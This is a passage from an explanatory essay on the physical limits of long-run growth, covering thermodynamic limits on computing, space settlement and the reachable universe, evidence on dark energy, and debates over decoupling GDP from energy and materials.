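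The bottom two rows would require almost perfectly reversible computing. If a kilogram of ordinary matter performed 10⁴⁰ operations a second and each one erased a bit, it would release 3×10¹⁹ watts of heat at room temperature, more than a million times the world's present energy use. Heat therefore limits any computer that erases bits as it runs to speeds far below the theoretical maximum.

Some published estimates of the gap are much larger. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that current AI hardware is about 5×10¹⁹ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. They compare the 1.8 joules a language model uses to produce a token, or fragment of a word, with the minimum energy needed to erase the 12 bits of information they assign to it. Most of this gap arises because producing a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations. Closing it would require both better hardware and a program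 that produces the same token with almost no irreversible steps.

### How much computation could the universe perform?

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, used the same formulas to estimate how many operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. The energy within the distance light has travelled is roughly ρc² × (ct)³, where ρ is the average density of matter and t is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, about 10¹²⁰. Matter and radiation could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by around 2001 had performed at most about 2×10³¹ operations.

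Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated a limit on all future computation. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so only some of its matter can ever be reached. They calculated that if machines travelled outwards at nearly the speed of light, turned matter into radiation and beamed it home, at most 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules could arrive. Accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation at about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K, so no computer can stay colder than that without constantly using energy. Dividing the total energy by the minimum needed to erase one bit at that temperature (Landauer's limit) gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits.

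This total assumes that every bit processed uses the full energy needed to erase it, so a reversible computer, which can take many steps between erasures, could exceed it. In other respects the total is a large overestimate, because no real civilisation would convert all reachable matter to energy or compute at that temperature without loss.

Even so, exponential growth would exhaust it quickly. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every 18 months, can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. Six hundred years at that rate is 400 doublings, which multiplies computing power by about 10¹²⁰. Some of those doublings have already happened, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports that Krauss later put the limit for our civilisation at under 400 years.

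### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Landauer's formula seems to imply that a civilisation could compute far more by waiting for the universe to cool. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K and is cooling as the universe expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilisations might collect resources early, then lie dormant until erasing a bit takes almost no energy. They called this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offered it as a reason why astronomers see no signs of aliens.

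The cosmic background will reach its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it is now. By that estimate, the Earth's mass alone would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today. According to the proposal, reversible computing wouldn't remove the incentive to wait, because creating blank memory and correcting errors will always require some erasures.

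Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the full gain is out of reach. At the final temperature, a civilisation spanning a supercluster of galaxies could in theory perform 10¹¹⁵ bit erasures, but it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each one. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the civilisation could then perform about 10⁹³ erasures.

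In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that waiting for the universe to cool is unnecessary. In their view, computers consume negentropy, which is the difference between a system's maximum possible disorder and its actual disorder. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature.

Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine, and the engine can erase bits by moving their disorder into the colder object. This can go on until both objects are equally warm. The number of erasures depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of outer space. The present universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and could absorb a computer's disorder. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder must go into the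 background radiation.

A civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought that matter to a single temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit would then be between its matter and the sky, and that difference grows as the sky cools. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel show that the number of possible erasures is then inversely proportional to the sky's final temperature, as the original proposal claimed. But the computation the civilisation had already done would not have reduced that later gain.

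The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, but it assumes extraordinary engineering. All present computers eventually release their heat into a sky at 3 K, and a civilisation that kept doing so would lose most of the extra computation a colder sky could allow. The model is also simplified, and Bennett, Hanson and Riedel note that there may be too little background radiation within reach to absorb unlimited heat, which would undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

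A civilisation with a fixed stock of negentropy would get the most computation from it by running its computers at an intermediate speed rather than as fast as possible. Friction uses more negentropy per step when a computer runs fast, and correcting errors uses more when it runs slowly, because errors have longer to build up.

On this view, a civilisation also has a reason to gain control of matter early, because stars constantly release heat into space, where nobody can recover the negentropy. How strong this reason is depends on the civilisation's technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. That loss would matter little to a civilisation that can turn any matter into energy, but one that depends on starlight would lose nearly all the energy it could use.

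## How fast can resources grow once a civilisation spreads through space?

Once a civilisation uses all the energy and matter around its own star, it can get more only by settling other stars. Because it can't travel faster than light, the time it takes to reach new stars slows growth long before the stars run out.

### A sphere that grows at a constant speed

Suppose settlers spread out in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years they occupy a sphere with this volume:

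volume = (4/3)π(vt)³

If stars are spread evenly, the settlers' resources are proportional to this volume, so they grow with the cube of time. After t years, each further year adds an outer shell equal to about 3/t of the sphere's volume. So resources grow by about 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000.

The growth rate does not depend on the speed v. Settlers who travel twice as fast have eight times the resources at every date, but their resources grow at the same percentage rate. An economy growing at 2% a year would grow eightfold in only about 105 years.

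The table compares the sphere with an economy that grows by 2% a year, with both set to 1 in year 100.

| Years since expansion began | Sphere's growth per year | Size of sphere | Size of economy growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 2% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 1% | 27 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 55 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 million | 10⁸⁵ |

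The sphere is ahead until about year 220, then falls further and further behind. Its doubling time is always about a quarter of its age, so a civilisation that has been expanding for a million years needs another 260,000 years to double its resources.

Machines that copy themselves don't change this. Their numbers can grow exponentially while raw material is nearby, but once they use it up, the next copies have to travel to get more.

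Stars are also spread unevenly through space. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a thin disc, so a sphere of settlement that has outgrown the disc's thickness gains new stars only around its rim. Beyond the disc, the next large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates the Milky Way's output at 4×10³⁷ watts and that of all the galaxies within reach at 4×10⁴⁶ watts. Energy use growing at Murphy's rate of tenfold per century would exceed the output of all those galaxies in about 3,300 years. But light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and growth from the Sun's output to the galaxy's over that time averages only 0.025% a year.

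### When growth is quadratic

Resources grow with the cube of time only while every settled place keeps supplying them. If each place is instead a fixed stock that settlers use up within a year of arriving, the resources available each year grow with the square of time. Their growth rate after t years is then 2/t a year, which is 0.02% after 10,000 years.

Whether the cubic or the quadratic model fits better depends on how long each place's resources last. Suppose the settlers use up a place over L years. For the first L years of the expansion, nothing has run out, so growth is cubic. Long after that, only the outer shell settled in the last L years is still supplying anything, and growth is close to quadratic. Starlight lasts for billions of years, and for trillions around the smallest stars, so a civilisation that lives on it keeps growing cubically for a very long time.

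A more capable civilisation might leave that path sooner. Stars turn only a tiny part of their mass into light, whereas Ord notes that dropping matter into a black hole converts 5.7% of its mass into energy. Settlers who did this quickly would get far more energy from each star but would soon have to move on. They might also collect matter and save it for a colder universe, as in the aestivation proposal. Their stock would then grow with the cube of time while their output stayed small. Ord suggests tracking the resources they secure rather than the value they produce each year.

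### A limit on every kind of growth

The cubic limit depends on the speed of light. In *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, Ord (2024) looks for a limit that would apply to any measurable quantity, including ones that need no new matter, such as the time between two events. He starts from the widely held but unproven assumption that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute anything that a physical device can.

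No Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If people knew the longest that a program of a given size could run before stopping, they could run any program of that size for that long and see whether it stopped. The Busy Beaver function gives this maximum running time for machines with n internal states. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and it eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. If a physical quantity grew faster than the Busy Beaver function, people could measure it and use the result to work out which programs stop. On Ord's assumption, no such quantity can exist.

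The Busy Beaver bound has almost no bearing on economic growth. The Busy Beaver function outgrows any exponential, so the bound permits 2% growth forever. Ord acknowledges that few people would have considered growth fast enough to break the bound, and that it would add little in practice if only finitely many arrangements of matter are possible within reach. The speed of light is a much tighter constraint on an economy that needs matter and energy.

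### How much of the universe is within reach

The expansion of the universe eventually ends growth through settlement. Space is stretching, which carries distant galaxies away from the Milky Way, the most distant ones fastest. In the standard cosmological model, dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, makes the expansion accelerate. Ord calculates that distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together as the Local Group, which won't stretch.

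A light signal leaving Earth today can eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years, and none beyond. Ord calls this region the affectable universe, and a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could reach the same region. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but less than 5% of the galaxies that people could in principle observe today.

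The edge of the reachable region moves inwards by about one light-year a year. The region has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, so each year it loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume, or roughly three galaxies. Ord calculates that waiting a million years before setting out would lose us about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay for the first billion years, when it reaches about a fifth of them, and rises to about four fifths after 10 billion. He sees little reason to rush, though how much the yearly loss matters morally is a separate question.

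These percentages hardly depend on speed, but the number of reachable galaxies does. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can go a tenth as far as light, so it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. Maintaining that speed takes energy, because expanding space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes.

The expansion of the universe also makes growth slower than cubic. Even at the speed of light, settlers would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99%. In a universe that wasn't expanding, the volume reached after 30 billion years would be about twelve times larger. After about 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be permanently cut off from the others, and settlers in the Local Group will have only its 55 galaxies.

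Long before then, the settlements would no longer form a single economy. Nobody can travel farther than about 8.2 billion light-years and still return, and that region holds only about 2 billion galaxies. Much of the matter within reach may also be useless. Ord estimates that 98% of it is either dark matter, which people don't know how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Dark energy would dwarf every other source if a civilisation could tap it, because in the standard model its total grows without limit as space expands, but nobody knows how to do that.

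### What if dark energy weakens?

All these distances assume that the density of dark energy never changes, which means that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w stays above −1/3, the acceleration ends and the limit on reachable galaxies disappears. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so a civilisation might have much less time.

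Recent surveys suggest that w has changed. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps galaxies and uses a typical spacing between them, about 500 million light-years today, as a ruler for measuring past expansion. Scientists express the strength of such evidence in sigmas. Noise alone would produce a deviation of three sigmas or more about 1 time in 370, and physicists usually wait for five sigmas before claiming a discovery.

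DESI's first three years of data differ from a constant dark energy density by 2.3 sigma on their own and by 3.1 sigma when combined with the background radiation from the early universe, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (volny.centrum.cz). Adding measurements of exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) notes that some catalogues weaken the evidence considerably. After the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its catalogue, the result using it was only 3.2 sigma. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma across three catalogues and five formulas for how dark energy's equation of state, w, might change.

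The evidence is therefore suggestive but not yet strong enough to claim a discovery. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Schilling also reports evidence that the rate of expansion is slowing, but another journalist, Lea (2026), reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the acceleration continues. An analysis of DESI's full five-year map of 47 million galaxies should follow in 2027.

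The usual fits put w above −1 today and below −1 in the past, as *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) explains. They use this formula:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the scale of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how fast w changes. The fits give a negative wₐ, so w rises as a increases and eventually passes −1/3. If the formula held forever, the acceleration would end and the reachable universe would have no edge. But cosmologists chose the formula to summarise past observations, and other formulas that fit those observations may give different predictions for the future.

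Even a universe without that edge wouldn't allow exponential growth. If dark energy faded completely and only matter governed the universe's expansion, distances between galaxies would grow as the two-thirds power of time. The number of galaxies reached by a civilisation spreading at light speed would then eventually grow only in proportion to time, slower than either the cubic or the quadratic. Total resources might be unlimited, but their percentage growth would still fall towards zero.

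Ord doubts that resources would be unlimited in practice. Most matter may have decayed by the time settlers arrived, and they would eventually meet any other expanding civilisations on every side. He doesn't rule out the physicist Freeman Dyson's scheme for getting unlimited computation from a finite amount of energy, but it needs structures that grow forever, so it can't work if dark energy stays constant. Schilling also mentions the remote possibility that the universe stops expanding and collapses.

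### Could a civilisation make the journey?

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that settling the reachable universe would take surprisingly little energy. They propose sending small machines that land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of themselves from local material and launch them at the other stars in the galaxy. They assume that people can eventually engineer anything nature already does and automate any task people can perform. A one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so they consider 30 grams a reasonable mass for a machine with its own AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a 1980 design.

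Stationary electromagnetic launchers at home would accelerate the machines, so each would carry only enough fuel to brake at its destination. Solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would supply the power. Each new collector would help to power the mining for the next, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a square kilometre of panels could grow into a swarm around the Sun in 31 years, which is about 55 doublings. Such fast growth is possible because the material and the sunlight are close together, and it would end when the swarm had captured the Sun's output.

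Armstrong and Sandberg considered three launch speeds and assumed that the machines would coast between galaxies. The last column shows how long the launchers would need all of the swarm's power.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for braking | Launch mass | Farthest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
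| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies, so they aren't directly comparable with Ord's 20 billion. Much of the shortfall in distance at low speeds comes from coasting: a ship that maintained half the speed of light would reach about 8.2 billion light-years, twice as far as the table's slowest probes. Launching 500-tonne machines instead of 30-gram ones would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still short compared with the journey.

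Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. They calculate that about 30 probes would have to be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, it would be about 700 trillion per galaxy by the same formula, and they accept that even leaving the Local Group would become difficult. Better shielding might help, but their design includes none.

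Astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence that such journeys are not easy. Civilisations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that this makes the absence of aliens more puzzling. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case the absence is little evidence of how hard the journey is. Or some unknown obstacle may stop every civilisation that tries, and then even cubic growth would be too optimistic.

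## Can economic output keep growing on a fixed supply of energy and materials?

Heat limits energy use on Earth, and growth through space settlement slows towards zero. Steady growth of output over thousands of years would therefore have to come almost entirely from decoupling, which means producing more without using correspondingly more energy and materials. Economists tend to be more hopeful about this than physicists. The broadcaster David Attenborough popularised the saying that only a madman or an economist believes in infinite growth in a finite environment. The economics writer Noah Smith objects to it in *How long can we sustain economic growth?* (2024), because he thinks growth often means using fewer resources than before. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* quotes a version by the economist Kenneth Boulding that is hard to dispute, because it mentions only growth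 in something physical.

### Recipes and ideas

Output is a measure of value, so it rises whenever people make something more valuable from the same inputs. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer compares production to cooking. If cooks could only make more of the same dishes, they would eventually run out of ingredients, but they also find better recipes. For example, coffee shops in the 1990s needed different lids for different sizes of cup. A small change to the shape of the cups let one lid fit them all, which saved storage space and time.

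Romer's *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* gives two reasons why growth could continue in a finite world. First, people can share a discovery without using it up. Any number of shops can use a new cup design, unlike a barrel of oil, which only one person can burn. Second, an incomprehensible number of discoveries remain to be made.

Romer illustrates the second reason by counting the ways to mix four of about 100 chemical elements in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with the smallest always 1. He gets 330 billion mixtures, which would take nearly a million years to test at 1,000 a day. He counts each mixture 24 times, once for each order of the four elements, so the correct figures are about 13 billion mixtures and 37,000 years. This hardly affects his point, because mixtures of five elements would take more than 8 million years to test.

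Researchers also make new discoveries by combining old ones, and Martin Weitzman (1998) built a growth model on this process in *Recombinant Growth*. The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, it gains 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas form another 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield 61 more. The next four rounds add about 110, 290, 1,300 and 17,000 ideas.

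The round after that has more than 150 million untried pairs. Testing them all at $1 million each would cost about seven times the output of the United States in 2020. From then on, research budgets limit progress, however many ideas remain. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In his model, growth can settle at a steady rate, stop if ideas become harder to combine and progress depends heavily enough on ideas, or explode if ideas become easier to combine.

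### How good is the best recipe?

A huge number of possible recipes doesn't guarantee that any of them is much better than the ones people already use. The economist George Akerlof reportedly remarked that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones therefore assumes that producers use only the best recipe found so far and asks how quickly it improves. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ recipes. In his model, N grows exponentially because the number of researchers does.

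The answer depends on how rare excellent recipes are. If the productivity of recipes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best recipe improves by a constant percentage each year. The same happens with an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are somewhat more common. If they are much more common, as in a lognormal distribution, growth accelerates. If they are much rarer, as in the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for lifespans, the best recipe improves by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. If there is a maximum possible productivity, researchers can only approach it. Jones proves his general condition for steady growth only for distributions with no maximum.

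His model can't show whether output could grow on a fixed energy supply, because labour is its only input to production. It also assumes that researchers learn the productivity of all 2ᴺ recipes that can be made from N ingredients, however large N becomes. Even if assessing each recipe required erasing only one bit, Krauss and Starkman's limit on all future computation would allow for only about 400 ingredients. By comparison, the US patent system has more than 150,000 detailed categories of technology. Researchers would need a way to recognise promising combinations without examining the rest, as good scientists already do to some extent.

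Income per person in Jones's model also grows at a rate proportional to population growth, so it eventually stops growing if population does. According to Smith, Jones argued at a conference in 2024 that slowing population growth will constrain the economy and that AI scientists are the only way to avoid this. But a fixed energy supply would limit how much computing AI scientists could use.

### Murphy's argument about the price of energy

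Murphy argues that output must stop growing soon after energy use does. He first made the case in the Do the Math blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) and developed it in his 2022 article.

Lighting has become about ten times as efficient each century, and at that pace it would reach its theoretical limit before 2100. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* reports an estimate that people could only about double the efficiency of their energy use. Once those gains ran out, further growth would have to come from activities that need few resources, such as counselling or trading fine art.

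Murphy supposes that low-resource activities make up half the economy when the use of energy and materials stops growing. If output keeps growing tenfold each century, physical goods make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, and food, energy and materials become "essentially free". He finds this absurd because everyone needs these goods and their supply is limited, so one person could buy them all and raise the price. He therefore expects their share of the economy to stop falling, and concludes that the rest of the economy must then stop growing too. If low-resource activities could never exceed 75% of the economy, an economy where they started at 50% could only double in size.

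### Does a tiny share contradict anything?

Nobody could corner the market as easily as Murphy suggests. In a world of 8 billion people, 0.5% of all spending equals the income of 40 million average people. At his rate of decline, it would take about 960 years for one average income to be enough to buy the whole supply. Prices would also rise during the buying, since other people would compete for what was left. A low price only means that people would pay little for a bit more, so the total supply can still be vital.

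Agriculture is a vital industry whose share of the economy has collapsed. Farming once employed most people in nearly every country, but it now accounts for only a percent or two of output in the richest countries. People can eat only so much, so as they became richer they spent most of their extra income on other things. Food is as necessary as ever, yet nobody has bought up the whole supply. Agriculture shows that a vital good can become a tiny share of spending if people have nearly as much of it as they want. But it only partly answers Murphy, because food production grew enormously over the same period, whereas he assumes a supply that has stopped growing.

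If people want more energy than they can get, its price rises relative to other goods, so its share of spending doesn't have to fall as output grows. Suppose the supply of other goods grew tenfold while the supply of energy stayed fixed and energy remained 5% of spending. A unit of energy would then cost ten times as much relative to other goods, and real output would grow about ninefold. Murphy's Scientific American article supposes that energy settles at 5% of GDP and concludes that the other 95% can't grow either, which doesn't follow.

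How far output can grow on a fixed supply of energy depends on how readily people substitute other goods for energy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their use of energy relative to other goods when its relative price rises by 1%. The table uses a standard model with a constant elasticity. Energy starts at 5% of spending and its supply is fixed, while the supply of everything else grows by 2.3% a year.

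| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in energy's relative price per century | Energy's share of spending after 100 years | After 300 years | Growth of output after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3-fold | 1.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% a year |
| 1 | 10-fold | 5% | 5% | 2.2% a year |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 34% | 98% | 0.04% a year |

Growth stops only in the last row, where energy takes almost all spending. Murphy's conclusion might therefore be right, but only if energy became a very large expense rather than a trivial one. Other goods could limit growth in the same way. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, mentions natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen tenfold.

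Salvador Pueyo's *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) makes a better physical argument against endless growth. The laws of thermodynamics require every economic activity to use some energy, so a fixed supply caps how many haircuts, films or counselling sessions an economy can provide each year. Once it reaches those caps, output can grow only if these goods and services get better or people replace them with more valuable ones.

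Murphy accepts that innovation and improvement could continue after growth ends. But real GDP is supposed to count a better product as more output, so his disagreement with the economists is partly about what to call growth. The larger disagreement is about whether the improvements could go on forever, which Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, both economists, have also debated.

### What decades of data show

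Relative decoupling means that resource use grows more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling means that resource use falls while output grows.

The world has achieved only relative decoupling of energy, meaning that energy use has grown more slowly than output but has still grown. Murphy finds that since 1960 energy use has grown by about 2% a year and output by about 3%, while energy use per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. Hein and Rudelle estimate that doubling energy use multiplies output by 2.8, which is almost the same relationship.

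Some rich countries have done better, and American energy use is now slightly below its 2007 peak, but part of such savings comes from importing goods. Pueyo cites studies published between 2010 and 2018 that account for trade and find no absolute decoupling, and another study that suggests resource use has started to grow faster than output again. The American figures are newer but don't account for trade.

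The limit on materials is separate from the limit on energy. People can recycle materials but not energy, so a country could reach one limit well before the other. In *Soothing Noah Smith's fears about a post-growth world*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that absolute decoupling of resource use from GDP is impossible for the world as a whole, and says that Smith confused resources with energy in an earlier exchange.

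Recycling doesn't remove the limit on materials either. Romeiro and Sá Earp (2013), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, build on a model by the economist William Baumol, who defined the effective stock of a resource as the usable amount left divided by the amount needed per unit of production. If a mine loses 1% of its copper a year but producers need 2% less copper per unit each year, the effective stock grows. Baumol proved that this could continue for a very long time but not forever, because each unit needs some minimum amount. Romeiro and Sá Earp add that every round of production and recycling releases some waste, which ecosystems can absorb only up to a point. Their theorem limits the mass and energy an economy uses rather than the value of its output, so it doesn't prove the title's claim that perpetual economic growth is impossible.

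Pueyo modelled whether innovation alone could produce absolute decoupling. In his model, the energy needed to make a product has a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks as producers gain experience and as technology improves for other reasons. He cites an estimate that those other improvements cut costs by about 1% a year. With production growing at 2%, total energy use would then fall only if each doubling of cumulative production also cut the shrinking part by more than about 29%. Even then, energy use would eventually grow as fast as production, because only the fixed minimum would be left. The model omits any shift in spending towards goods that need less energy.

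This evidence covers too little time to show what could happen over thousands of years. Since 1960, energy use per dollar of output has roughly halved once. To keep output growing by 2% a year on a fixed supply of energy, energy use per dollar would have to halve every 35 years, or about 29 times in a thousand years. The short record is also weak evidence against decoupling, because energy supplies grew throughout it, so it doesn't show how people would adapt if supplies stopped growing.

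### What would endless GDP growth mean?

GDP may also be the wrong measure over such long periods. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to output. Trammell explains that this average measures prosperity reliably only if people all have the same tastes and divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor, but rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do.

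New goods can therefore make people better off while lowering GDP growth. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People still have all the food they would have had, plus music. But they gradually spend a larger share of their money on quartets, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

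GDP can also grow forever while wellbeing barely rises. Trammell assumes there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy a single good, so before quartets are introduced, GDP in his economy could grow by 5% a year forever while wellbeing approached a ceiling. Suppose the wellbeing from each good is c/(1 + c), a formula of the kind he uses, where c is the quantity consumed. Increasing food from 9 units to 99 then multiplies output by 11 but raises wellbeing only from 0.9 to 0.99.

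He also shows that GDP depends on the order in which changes happen, so two economies that end up with the same goods can have different GDPs. GDP can therefore rise even if people end up with the same goods they started with. The table applies his definition of real growth to an economy with the wellbeing formula above.

| Stage | Food | Quartets | Real GDP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
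| Food becomes plentiful | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Musicians introduce quartets | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| Food becomes scarce again | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Musicians stop playing quartets | 1 | 0 | 9.4 |

The increase in food counts in full toward GDP because people buy only food at the time. The later decrease counts for less because by then people spend at least half their money on quartets. Quartets add more to GDP when they arrive than they subtract when they disappear, because people spend a larger share of their money on them when food is plentiful.

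Each cycle would raise real GDP 9.4-fold, equivalent to about 113 years of growth at 2%. The economy could repeat the cycle forever without ever producing more than 9 units of food and 1 of quartets. No real economy would do this, but the example shows that GDP can grow without limit even if there is a physical limit on every good. In principle, GDP could grow by 2% a year forever on a fixed supply of energy without making anyone better off.

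Trammell thinks GDP is useful for comparing countries, or years and centuries within one country, because life is nearly always better in the ones with higher GDP. But he objects to using it to compare possible futures over decades or longer. To measure how fast a civilisation uses up the resources within its reach, he suggests tracking its energy use. To measure how well off people are, he prefers an index based on interest rates and on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

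## Can each atom be made to hold ever more value?

GDP could in principle rise forever on a fixed supply of energy, but only because it is an imperfect index. It is less clear whether life could keep getting better at a steady rate. Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky both doubt it, and they compare thousands of years of growth with the number of atoms people could reach in that time.

### Economies per atom

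In *Limits To Growth* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years. Over 10,000 years, output would double about 667 times, growing by a factor of roughly 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms and holds most of the mass within a million light-years. Nobody could travel more than 10,000 light-years in that time, so 10⁷⁰ is a very generous estimate of how many atoms people could use. Each atom would have to produce as much as 10¹³⁰ of today's economies. With ten billion people in each economy, every atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at present living standards, one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times as well, or some mixture.

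Slower growth only postpones the problem. Even if output doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years. Hanson concluded that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could grow, and he expects average incomes to fall after that.

Karnofsky's 8,200 years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by a smaller factor, about 3×10⁷⁰. He calculated that the galaxy has 5.4×10⁶⁹ atoms by dividing the highest published estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The economy would then be worth about six of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. People could not fetch more atoms from outside, because the galaxy's mass extends about 129,000 light-years from its centre and even light would travel only 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years.

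Most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) use a smaller total mass for the galaxy and estimate that about 6.5% of it is ordinary matter, which gives roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. With that many atoms, 2% annual growth would produce the equivalent of today's world economy for every atom after about 7,900 years.

Sandberg and Manheim also imagined that people converted the whole galaxy into something valuable. They compared the proceeds over 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the galaxy, with the present value of humanity's income. The table gives the average yearly return.

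| What people make of the galaxy | Yearly return over 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | 0.075% |
| 4×10⁴⁰ people who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| The same people, each producing as much as the whole world does now | 0.1% |
| The same people, each producing $10¹⁰⁰ a year | 0.3% |

These people would need no air, food or planets, and in the last row each would produce 10⁸⁶ times as much as the whole world does today. The return would still be far below 2% a year, a rate that would multiply output by 10⁸⁶⁰ over 100,000 years.

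### More lives or better lives

No physical law fixes how much value an atom can support, so six world economies per atom would not break one. The limit on energy use is different, because under the laws of physics the Earth could not stay cool if people used enough energy to boil the oceans. The atoms argument therefore needs a further premise, either about how many lives matter can support or about how good a life can be.

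Physics does limit the number of lives. Hanson's figures would require 10²¹⁰ people in the galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim calculate from Bekenstein's limit on memory that the galaxy can hold about 10¹⁰⁶ bits, so 10¹⁰⁴ people would have to share each bit.

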